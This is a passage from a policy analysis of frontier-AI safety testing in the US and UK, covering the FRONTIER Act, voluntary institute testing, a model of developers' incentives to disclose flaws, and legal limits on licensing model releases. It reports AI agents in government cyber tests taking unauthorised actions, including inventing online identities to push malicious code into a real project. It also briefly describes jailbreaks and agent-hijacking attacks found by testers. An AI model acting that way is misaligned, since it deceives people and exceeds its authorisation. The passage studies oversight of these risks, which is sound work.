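Trahan has since moved away from that clause. On 19 November she released an outline, but not the full text, of a version that would leave stronger state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

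None of these federal bills had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed that bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Any bill that has not passed lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, but a Republican president will still be able to veto bills. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring expect pressure for frontier-safety legislation but call its scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). At a Washington panel on 1 December, a Republican state legislator from Utah and the head of a privacy group both doubted that a comprehensive law would pass within a year (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

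### What would be left for the US center

The two Obernolte-Trahan versions treat the center very differently. The June draft would have written it into law for the first time, with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, and let it pay technical experts more than the usual government rates. Its director would have held most of the powers over developers and verifiers. The center would have set the rules for a private testing market and judged whether verifiers were competent.

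The FRONTIER Act does not mention the center. It gives those duties to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Secretary would appoint this official, apparently without the presidential nomination and Senate consent that other under secretaries of commerce need. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the definitions creates the job, with no budget, no special hiring powers and little authority to charge fees. An office that does not yet exist would have to meet the 180-day deadline for writing the rules.

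The bill does not stop the center from helping. The Under Secretary could borrow its staff. Before making a final finding against a developer, the Secretary must apply any testing methods the department has published, and the center is the obvious body to write them. But the bill does not require the department to publish any methods, and if it publishes none, the Secretary does not have to make this assessment.

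### Who pays, who knows, and who acts

Verifiers have a conflict of interest because the companies they check also choose and pay them. A strict verifier may lose a customer to a lenient one, and with so few companies above the $5 billion line, losing one customer could ruin a verifier. Sexton fears that badly designed verifiers would become rubber stamps. Keith reports that Utah lawmakers considering mandatory audits are also asking how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies pick their own auditors.

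Fathom, a group that supports the FRONTIER Act, replies that the bill holds competing verifiers to one public standard and lets the government revoke a verifier's licence if its work fails in practice. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding, and government auditors would report on the verifiers' independence every year. These rules should catch the more obvious conflicts of interest. But revocation is a weaker deterrent than it looks, because clear proof that a verifier was too lenient may come only from the kind of disaster the verifier was meant to prevent. The bill also shields licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless they engaged in wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

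A better safeguard is the department's power to order a second assessment to check the first. A verifier has reason to be careful if it knows a rival may repeat its work. Salvador's officials would similarly repeat a sample of a developer's tests. Congress could go further and have the government collect the fees and assign the verifiers, whom the bill lets developers choose.

Secrecy is a harder problem. The bill entitles verifiers to a developer's unredacted records but gives them no way to get classified intelligence, which they may need to judge how much a model would help a particular attacker. Security clearances could partly solve this, since many defence contractors already employ people who hold them. The government could also test for the most secret dangers itself and leave the rest to verifiers, but it would then be relying on the institutes again for the cases that matter most.

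Dividing the work also risks keeping findings from the people who act. Something close to this happened before the June order against Anthropic. The US government had tested how well Fable 5's safeguards held up under long attack before the launch, but according to Sexton, the officials who heard about the jailbreak from another company had not been involved in those evaluations. The decision was based on that tip. Officials later lifted the restrictions without explaining why.

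The FRONTIER Act deals with part of this by sending each assessment to the government and the developer at the same time. It does less about the last step, because the Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but need not take the advice, may issue a provisional order before anyone has prepared a technical assessment, and may receive a 72-hour warning and do nothing. If a report were lost or ignored, the release would go ahead under the Act but would be delayed under Belfield's proposal, because the regulator would have to approve a high-risk model before its release.

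## The case for voluntary testing, and whether gatekeeping would cost cooperation

The case for voluntary testing starts with the reason developers have to keep bad news from any official body that can delay a release. At present the institutes see unfinished models, versions without safeguards and lists of known weaknesses, and they cannot block a launch over what they find. Supporters of this system expect that if the institutes became certifiers, developers would hand over the minimum and have lawyers check it first. The same worry applies to a separate regulator if it would see the institutes' findings.

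### What developers share now

In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of what it had given the two institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes UK AISI's attacks on the safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some of the refusals removed, its internal guidance on what counts as misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts so the testers could keep attacking.

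From May to August the two teams met about once a week. UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI repaired the product, changed how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its filters in response. OpenAI says that by the end, an attacker needed sophisticated techniques to get past the whole system and would set off many warnings while developing them.

The US center found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was working on and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The center's staff first thought nobody could exploit the flaws, but then they combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The center had early access to the agent, but its staff attacked the version OpenAI had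 already released, so a gate at launch would not have caught these flaws. OpenAI argues that continuing work can achieve more than a single round of tests before deployment.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access. The company provided models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, descriptions of how its safeguards worked, vulnerabilities it had already documented, and direct access to the scores its filters gave each message. Government testers found that falsely claiming a human had reviewed some material could get it past a filter. They also built a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges by encoding them, and Anthropic redesigned its safeguards against that whole class of attack. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the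 work was voluntary and benefited from non-public tools and details of the safeguards.

The companies wrote these accounts themselves and chose the examples, so the accounts are poor evidence about flaws they withheld. They do show that developers have shared documented weaknesses in their own products with government testers. A company would have been more hesitant to do that if it expected the testers to decide on its next launch. But neither company said it would share less with a certifier, so the claim that gatekeeping would reduce cooperation is still a prediction.

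### Why officials prefer persuasion

Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, defended the voluntary system before MPs on 8 July 2026. He said he knew of no country outside the United States with a statutory right to test models before release, and that Britain was the only other country with early access to the closed frontier models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Britain had this access "as a result of capability, not statute", he said, and anyone who wanted to change the mechanism would have to show that the outcome would be better (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026).

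His argument is strongest for Britain because its legal power over these companies is limited. Narayan told the committee that none of them trains its models or is legally based there. (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American.) A British gate could delay a launch in Britain, but a company that disliked the conditions could launch everywhere else first. British testers might then lose early access to a model that foreign hackers could already use against British targets.

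Other people close to the institutes also describe access as something the testers earned. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that developers respected UK AISI very highly and that this was why it had early access (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). CEPA, a Washington think tank, credits part of the companies' trust to UK AISI's recruitment of staff from DeepMind and other leading labs. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US center, said in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* that all the leading developers had committed to work with it, but she was describing how her institute worked, not arguing against gatekeeping.

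The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) argues against making UK AISI a regulator, warning that this would damage its trusted position with industry. The paper recommends that Parliament make UK AISI a statutory body independent of ministers. Its six authors included a former senior adviser to the technology secretary, and they consulted people from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta.

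The same paper conceded that companies in other sectors often ignore voluntary codes when nobody monitors or enforces them. It therefore suggested that UK AISI should report publicly on compliance and that ministers could use its evidence to impose penalties. This weakens the argument from trust, because a developer that fears bad findings will lead to delays or penalties has a reason to hide them whether the tester or a minister makes the decision.

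Governments can also start voluntary testing quickly and change it easily. Lawfare, a legal publication, noted that the US center could run a voluntary testing period under existing law, but that the president's authority to make vetting compulsory was unclear. OpenAI and the center extended their work from dangerous knowledge to the security of agents without a rule change. A statute that listed the tests might have left agents out, because few people used them when the first agreements were signed.

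Flexibility can also lead to less testing. At the July hearing Charlie Maynard, an MP, said that UK AISI had been unable to verify the final safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and had only interim results for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because the testing period was so short. Narayan disputed that UK AISI had been unable to evaluate the models and offered the committee more detail. Even so, a voluntary tester has no right to insist on more time. Narayan called the country's access "very tenuous". Researchers told MPs the same week that Britain could not count on keeping access to the most advanced systems (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, 2026).

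### A model of the decision to disclose

A simple calculation shows when the fear of a gate should matter. Suppose a developer finds a flaw shortly before a launch and must decide whether to tell the testers. Let *b* be the value of the help it would get in fixing the flaw, *p* the chance that telling them delays the launch, and *D* the cost of that delay. If the developer cares only about money, it will disclose the flaw when

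*b* > *pD*.

Under voluntary testing *p* should be close to zero, so even a little help is worth having. A gate raises *p*. The law can offset this by punishing concealment. Let *q* be the chance that officials discover a hidden flaw and *F* the penalty for hiding it. The developer now discloses when

*b* + *qF* > *pD*.

In an example with invented figures, the testers' help is worth $2 million to a company, and disclosure has a 20 per cent chance of causing a delay that costs $50 million. The expected cost of disclosure is then $10 million, which is $8 million more than the help is worth. If officials would discover one hidden flaw in ten, the penalty must exceed $80 million to make disclosure worthwhile. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's minimum fine of $1 million a day would take 80 days to reach that sum.

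The answer changes a great deal with the inputs:

| Change to the example | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| None | More than $80 million |
| Officials discover half of hidden flaws | More than $16 million |
| Officials discover one hidden flaw in 50 | More than $400 million |
| Disclosure causes a delay one time in 20 | More than $5 million |
| The testers' help is worth $6 million | More than $40 million |
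| A delay costs only $10 million | Any penalty at all |

Better detection of concealment can replace very large fines. A certifier with a legal right to see internal records, like the verifiers in the FRONTIER Act, would catch more than testers who see only what a company offers. A gate could also make delays rarer and shorter, for example by letting a developer launch a narrower release on time while it fixes a flaw.

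A fine for concealing flaws would not apply to a company that never looks for them, and it would give companies a reason not to look. A release gate would therefore need to require particular tests, or the certifier would have to run them itself.

The model also gives a different result for open-weight developers. Most of the help that OpenAI and Anthropic described went into filters, monitoring and account bans. A developer about to publish its weights gains much less from that help, so *b* is smaller and even a slight risk of delay could lead it to stay silent. Voluntary testing therefore offers the least to open-weight developers, whose mistakes are the hardest to reverse.

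So far the calculation has assumed that a developer that keeps quiet faces no delay, which may be wrong. Testers might find the flaw themselves late in the process, when fixing it takes longer. If silence carries its own risk of delay, *s*, the condition becomes

*b* + *qF* > (*p* − *s*)*D*.

If disclosure still brings a 20 per cent chance of the $50 million delay, but silence brings a 25 per cent chance of it, the right-hand side becomes minus $2.5 million. The developer should then disclose even if it gets no help and faces no fine. Whether a gate discourages candour depends heavily on whether disclosure or silence is more likely to cause a delay, and other industries have arrangements of both kinds.

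### Pilots and drug makers

American aviation is the best precedent for the worry that gatekeeping would cost cooperation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the industry had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

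The FAA set up a national reporting programme in 1975 and promised not to punish most people who used it. Many pilots and air traffic controllers still did not trust the agency that could take away their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no power over them, to run the programme. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976 and has received about two million reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report, except in cases of accidents and crimes. The FAA may still penalise a pilot whose violation it discovers by other means, but it waives the penalty if the pilot reported the event to NASA within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately, and meets a few other conditions.

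The FAA kept the power to license pilots and approve aircraft throughout. Strict gatekeeping and candid reporting can therefore coexist if people can report to someone other than the gatekeeper. Supporters of a separate AI regulator could copy this arrangement by letting the institutes take reports in confidence while the regulator decides on releases.

A reporting system modeled on NASA's would work less well for AI. NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands, but only a few companies make frontier models, and the regulator would often guess whose model a report described. Pilots also report mostly on flights that have ended safely, so the lesson can reach other crews without the pilot's name, whereas a flaw in an unreleased model bears directly on the regulator's next decision. If an institute kept quiet about a serious flaw the day before a model's weights went online, it would be withholding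 the fact that mattered most. The law could protect the developer from punishment for the flaw, as the FAA's waiver protects pilots, but it could not reasonably protect the launch date, which is what *pD* measures.

Drug makers behave differently towards the FDA, whose approval they need. A company usually meets the agency's staff before its first human trial, before the large late-stage trials, and before it applies for approval. It can also ask the agency to agree in writing to the design of a late-stage trial. Companies raise doubts at these meetings because the agency will examine the evidence anyway, and a refusal after an expensive trial costs far more than a redesign before it. In the model's terms, a company risks more delay by staying silent than by disclosing its doubts.

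Required approval does not make every company honest. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty to failing to report safety data on its diabetes drug Avandia to the FDA, as part of a $3 billion settlement that also covered the illegal promotion of other drugs. But the drug industry as a whole shows that companies can consult a regulator early and closely even when it has the power to block their products.

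The comparison with drugs would hold for AI only if developers knew what they had to prove, as drug companies roughly do. Without a written requirement, a developer that admits a flaw cannot tell whether officials will help fix it or refuse the release, so saying nothing may look safer. The comparison therefore supports mandatory approval with clear requirements much better than mandatory approval that officials decide case by case.

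### Anthropic's commitments after June 2026

Some evidence on how developers react to government power comes from the American order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. The Commerce Department lifted it on 30 June. The same day, in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made four commitments to the US government:

1. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give government partners expanded early access to both the model and its safeguards before a broad release. Its own technical staff will work alongside the testers.
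2. It will quickly tell the relevant agencies about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the new safeguards it builds in response, and give officials its threat reports before it publishes them.
3. It will set up teams to work on the government's research priorities and supply a significant amount of computing power for official testing.
4. It will help the government and other companies to write a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

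Anthropic said these promises combined existing work with new proposals, and it had already worked with the US government on testing for nearly two years. It is therefore hard to say how much the order added.

Several details suggest compliance. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a letter that Anthropic had pledged to deter security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the jailbreak behind the order more than 99 per cent of the time, although its own tests had found that weaker models could reproduce everything in the report that prompted the order. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often, a drawback that a company free to choose might well have rejected. An analyst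 at Constellation Research commented that the promised "collaboration" probably looks like regulation to most people.

Other details suggest that Anthropic also wanted something from the arrangement. The pledges in Lutnick's letter are vaguer than the company's own list, which includes staff and computing power. Anthropic is also drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, based on how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works for, and how easy it is to use and to find. If officials and companies had agreed on such a scale before June, Anthropic could have argued that the flaw was minor. An agreed scale would make disclosure less risky for Anthropic and everyone else by lowering the chance that disclosing a small flaw leads to a shutdown. Anthropic also wrote that the resulting rules should eventually be "codified in strong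 regulation" that applies equally to all frontier developers.

The most plausible reading is that government pressure enlarged a partnership that already existed. That counts against the simplest form of the worry, that developers will pull back once officials start blocking models. Anthropic's models were offline for 19 days, yet the company promised more access. But candour is harder to promise and to check than early access. A company can deliver a model a month early while its engineers become more careful about what they write down.

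The order also undermined the argument for voluntary testing, which assumes that *p* is close to zero. After June, no American developer could be sure of that. With the illustrative figures above and no penalty for hiding, a developer should stay silent if it thinks disclosure carries more than a 4 per cent chance of delay, because 4 per cent of $50 million is the $2 million that the help is worth. An informal gate therefore gives developers the same fear as a formal one, without the written requirement or the penalty for concealment that could counteract it.

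However, the order followed a report by researchers at Amazon. Anthropic had not volunteered the flaw to the government, and it was not protected by staying silent. Developers could reasonably conclude that they would do better to report a flaw themselves, since someone else may report it first.

OpenAI, too, limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". The executive order under which the companies share models calls their participation voluntary. But Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, argued that it had in effect become an involuntary licensing regime, according to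 SmarterX, an AI education company. By July the government was negotiating with developers over voluntary standards that would set benchmarks and timelines for new models (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, citing the Financial Times).

A month after the order, the companies behind Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were evidently still letting British government testers work without the usual cyber filters. On 25–28 July UK AISI ran 122 cyber tests on agents powered by the two models. In ten of the runs the agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions, eWeek reports. One agent invented online identities and tried to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a real open-source project. The attempt failed, and UK AISI found no resulting harm in the real world. UK AISI published these unflattering results, but it has no power over releases,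 and both models were already on the market. The tests are therefore weak evidence of what a company would tell an American official who could delay its next launch.

### Cooperation as a way to avoid regulation

Critics of voluntary testing say developers are open to it because it helps keep binding rules away. The history of the American executive order gives them some support. According to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, an earlier draft would have required a 90-day review. AI companies, including developers that had been sharing models for years, objected that compulsory testing would slow them down and help Chinese rivals. The version that President Trump signed asks for voluntary access up to 30 days before release.

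They may have objected mainly to the 90 days. But a developer can welcome testing and still want to control its terms. OpenAI has called for the federal government to lead testing of the most advanced systems through a stronger US center, within a single national regime. That might improve the testing, and it would also spare the company many different state laws. When OpenAI first offered the government early access to its models, Schwartz warned in *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government* that the company's lobbying for favourable rules could undermine the point of an independent institute.

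Voluntary access can hold back legislation even if every company is sincere. Narayan argued to MPs that Britain already gets the access it wants, so any new law needs to be justified. That becomes harder as developers cooperate more, but the country still has no legal remedy if they stop. RAND, the American research organisation, notes that competitive pressure raises doubts about self-regulation, but also warns that overly strict security rules could burden small firms and limit innovation.

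Sincere cooperation and avoidance look alike when developers give up little by sharing, so the most useful evidence would come from cases where they have more to lose, such as a serious finding just before a launch. In the Lords exchange of June 2026, a peer said that UK AISI had found ways round Fable 5's guardrails before its release, including some that could let a user extract instructions for dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister replied that the government had advised companies and regulators on the risks, but did not address the claim about the release. Anthropic says that nobody found a universal jailbreak, but testers could still have found narrower ones. To judge the decision, an outsider would need to know how serious the flaws were and whether Anthropic had fixed them by launch day. A record of developers postponing or narrowing launches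 after bad results would be strong evidence of sincerity. If they always launched on schedule after such results, the critics would have the better case.

The European Union offers another test, because its AI Office can now compel access while UK AISI still has to ask for it. If fear of enforcement makes developers less candid, the same company should give the AI Office little more than the law requires but keep volunteering unflattering findings to UK AISI. If developers cooperate mainly to prevent new laws, they should share less with UK AISI once British ministers have clearly given up on legislating, or once a law has passed.

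Developers' internal records would be the most direct evidence. A regulator with the power to demand them could compare the flaws a developer knew about on a given date with those it had reported to the testers. A gap that opened only after the June order would support the worry that gatekeeping reduces cooperation. If the gap was already wide in 2025, when the institutes had no power over launches, developers were less candid under voluntary testing than its defenders claim.

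Outsiders cannot reliably tell which companies take part. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI the same early access that Google DeepMind had given for Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on models under test, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In July he named Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI to the Commons committee but did not mention xAI or Meta. After each launch, UK AISI could publish when it received the model, which safeguards were off, what it found and what the developer fixed. This would need no new law, but a developer that disliked its record could withhold its next model.

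## Legal power and access to unreleased models

Neither UK AISI nor the US center can compel a developer to do anything, including share a model, allow more time to test it or delay a launch. Their staff have tested unreleased models only when a company agreed to share them.

In Britain, the founding paper of 2023 ruled out a regulatory role, and Parliament has not changed that since. In October 2025 an MP asked for an assessment of how mandatory testing would affect public risk. Narayan replied, according to Hansard, that UK AISI tests models "in voluntary collaboration" with developers and had by then tested more than 30. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) has a section on the lack of statutory powers to access models.

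The US center has even less legal backing, because no statute created it. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May 2026 that the center had no permanent legal standing and that Congress had passed none of the bills that would grant it. A commerce secretary can therefore change the center's mission without Congress, as Lutnick did in 2025.

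In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct and question industry. The order required developers of the largest models to report their training activities and the results of their own safety tests, but not to hand over the models. Trump revoked it on the day he returned to office in January 2025.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

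Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives federal officials a regular role before release, but only by invitation. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cyber-security agency 60 days to set up two things.

The first was a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency consults other officials and then decides how well a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model". Officials may share the assessments with developers "as appropriate".

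The second was a voluntary framework under which a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- choose, together with officials, which partners get the model early.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offers three days is still within the framework. The period is counted back from the release to partners, which may come weeks before the public launch. Government testers could therefore see a model well before the public does, although nothing requires a developer to leave a gap between the two releases.

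The benchmark covers only hacking, so it would not cover a model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was mediocre at cyber-attacks. Any official testing for that danger would have to come through the US center's own agreements. The order does not name the center, and it mentions NIST's director only as the person through whom the Commerce Department is consulted. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which drew on reporting by The Wall Street Journal. The center was expected to keep evaluating models, but it was unclear whether it could still share its findings publicly.

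Of the five parts of a release certificate, the order supplies a test, a threshold and an official who applies the threshold. It lacks a consequence, because the developer of a model that crosses the threshold is only invited to share the model. The threshold is also secret, so customers could not learn what a model had passed or failed.

Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section may be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models. Officials therefore cannot cite the section as authority to require approval before release. The word "publication" extends this protection to open-weight models.

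The protection applies only to that section, so it did not prevent the Commerce Department from using export controls against Anthropic within two weeks. Developers also cannot enforce it, because under section 5(c) the order creates no right that anyone can rely on in court. A company that thought the voluntary scheme had become compulsory would have to argue that no statute gave officials the power to require participation.

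### The May draft

The White House had considered going further. On 5 May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that officials were weighing a formal government role in vetting all new models before release. Others in the administration wanted the government to have first access but no power to block releases.

The second group had largely won by the time a draft was circulating later that month. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, finds two notable differences between the rejected draft and the signed order. The draft allowed up to 90 days of early access, which some industry officials had wanted to cut to 14 and the signed order cut to 30. The draft also left the Commerce Secretary out of the consultations. The Next Web had described the 90 days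 as a required review. If BGR's comparison is right, access was voluntary in both versions, and the industry's lobbying shortened the maximum access period without removing any requirement, since the draft had none.

Lawyers doubted that the scheme would stay optional. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" and pointed to the machinery it set up. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) said the order could become a basis for more substantial federal oversight and suggested that developers consider whether to include the 30-day period in their release plans.

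In June, before the framework existed, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI said that such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers*.

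A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases and that companies participate voluntarily. Yet developers would now need explicit government approval for their lists of early partners, according to TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. Officials finished the framework in August, but the White House had still not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Developers therefore face an approval process that has no basis in statute and no public rules.

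### Could Congress license the publication of weights?

Legally requiring certification before a model's release in the United States would take an act of Congress, and even that might not be enough for open-weight models, because publishing weights may count as speech protected by the First Amendment. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, meaning a rule that stops people from publishing something unless an official agrees first. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers go on printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a ban.

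The closest precedent for software concerns encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, but export rules required him to get a licence. A federal appeals panel ruled two to one in 1999 that this requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to exchange ideas and that the rules let officials delay indefinitely without proper court review. The decision has little force today because the full court agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the panel's opinion, and the government relaxed the rules before the judges could rule again. In 2000 another appeals court agreed, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code.

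Whether the same holds for model weights is unsettled. One argument that it does is that researchers publish weights to share their results and let others examine and build on them. An argument against is that people write source code partly for other people to read, whereas weights are billions of numbers that a training run produces and that nobody reads for their meaning. The Bernstein majority stressed that it was not treating all software as expression.

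A court might also accept that weights are speech and still allow a restriction. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), appeal judges agreed that a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs was speech, but they upheld an order against posting it because the law was aimed at what the program did. A restriction of that kind survives if it serves a substantial government interest and does not burden much more speech than necessary. A licence requirement for models shown to be capable of serious cyber-attacks would have a fair chance under this test, and a better one than a requirement for every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which would cover harmless models too.

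A court could strike down an otherwise lawful licensing scheme because of its procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film censorship law and ruled that under any such scheme the censor must decide quickly, go to court promptly to keep a ban in place, and carry the burden of proof. Salvador's plan, modelled on aircraft approval, instead makes the developer prove that its model meets every requirement. That burden is normal in aircraft approval, but aircraft are not speech. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act are closer to the *Freedman* conditions, since a provisional order expires quickly and the Commerce Secretary has to justify it if the developer demands a hearing.

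A duty to submit models for testing, without a government power to refuse release, would be easier to defend. Developers might object that the government was taking their trade secrets, but in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court accepted that a company has little basis for that claim if it hands over data in return for permission to sell a pesticide, knowing how the government may use the data. Licensing a hosted model would also be easier to defend than licensing a downloadable one, because the government would be regulating a service that a company runs on its own computers. Companies might still argue that the model's answers are speech. The constitutional risk is therefore greatest for open-weight models, where requiring approval before release would matter most.

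### Britain's promised law

British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so a British government with a majority could give UK AISI or a regulator whatever powers it wanted. In February 2024, when Labour was in opposition, its technology spokesman, Peter Kyle, said that a Labour government would replace the voluntary arrangement with a statutory code requiring companies to share their test results. The party's manifesto that summer promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. In November 2024 Kyle, by then technology secretary, said that a bill within a year would make the testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers.

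In June 2025 an MP asked whether the UK government would make pre-deployment testing mandatory. Feryal Clark, the minister who answered in July, said that the government "will bring forward AI legislation", according to Hansard, but she did not say that testing would be compulsory. No AI bill followed. IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026) noted that the King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's plans for new laws, did not include one.

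In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Asked about a law to force testing before deployment, Narayan told Reuters in August that if regulation came to seem a useful way of protecting the public, "of course, we will look at it", according to IT Pro's *Reports*. He made no commitment, but IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* counted the interview among the clearest signs that ministers were prepared to legislate if voluntary measures failed.

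On 12 October Narayan went a little further, saying in a speech, "We will legislate wherever necessary." He was referring to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which had reached the House of Lords. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that ministers planned amendments to the bill on reporting serious AI incidents and near misses. In IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said the speech contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She said the duty to report might fall only on the victims of an incident, such as operators of essential services, and not on the AI companies.

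In November, the Commons committee called for a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from UK AISI that could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training, and delay or prohibit deployment. As the Society for Computers & Law describes the proposal, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, UK AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the result. Developers would have to give independent evaluators meaningful access. A material change in a system would trigger a new assessment, which is close to the withdrawal rule that a certificate needs.

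Ministers normally take about two months to answer such a report. The prime minister's first statement after it, on 30 November, was still about cooperation. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, asked companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation. By early December 2026, more than two years after the manifesto, UK AISI still had no statutory power to access a model.

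### What developers hand over, and for how long

The US center's voluntary agreements with developers fill part of this gap. The first two, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, gave the center access to major new models before and after their release. They also covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Both companies later renegotiated their agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

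The May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI follow the same pattern and allow testing in classified settings. NIST says that evaluators from other parts of government may take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group, and that the two sides drafted flexible terms so they could respond to rapid progress. Developers often provide models with safeguards reduced or removed. Tom's Hardware concluded that all five major American developers were now taking part, but the five did not include Meta, which has published the weights of many of its models.

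NIST's announcement sets no minimum period of access, no deadline for delivering a model and no penalty for failing to deliver one. In practice the developer picks the launch date and the testers get whatever time is left. That can be ample, as when UK AISI worked with OpenAI on its safeguards from May to August 2025 and when several teams spent weeks attacking Fable 5 before its launch. It can also be too short, as Maynard complained it was for GPT-5.5.

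A certifier could not work if it had only the time left before a release date the developer had already set, because a developer that delivered its model late would shorten its own examination. The FDA avoids this by starting its review period when a company submits an application, so a late submission delays the launch. The June order's 30 days do not have that effect, since a developer can still announce a release date first and leave the government whatever days remain.

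### Access refused, halted and restored

In May 2024, half a year after the Bletchley summit, a Commons committee found that UK AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the committee called on the next government to name any company that had refused such testing in breach of what it had agreed at the summit.

Access then improved, and in June 2026 a minister told the Lords that UK AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have had both Mythos and Fable before release (Hansard). Access was then interrupted twice within three months.

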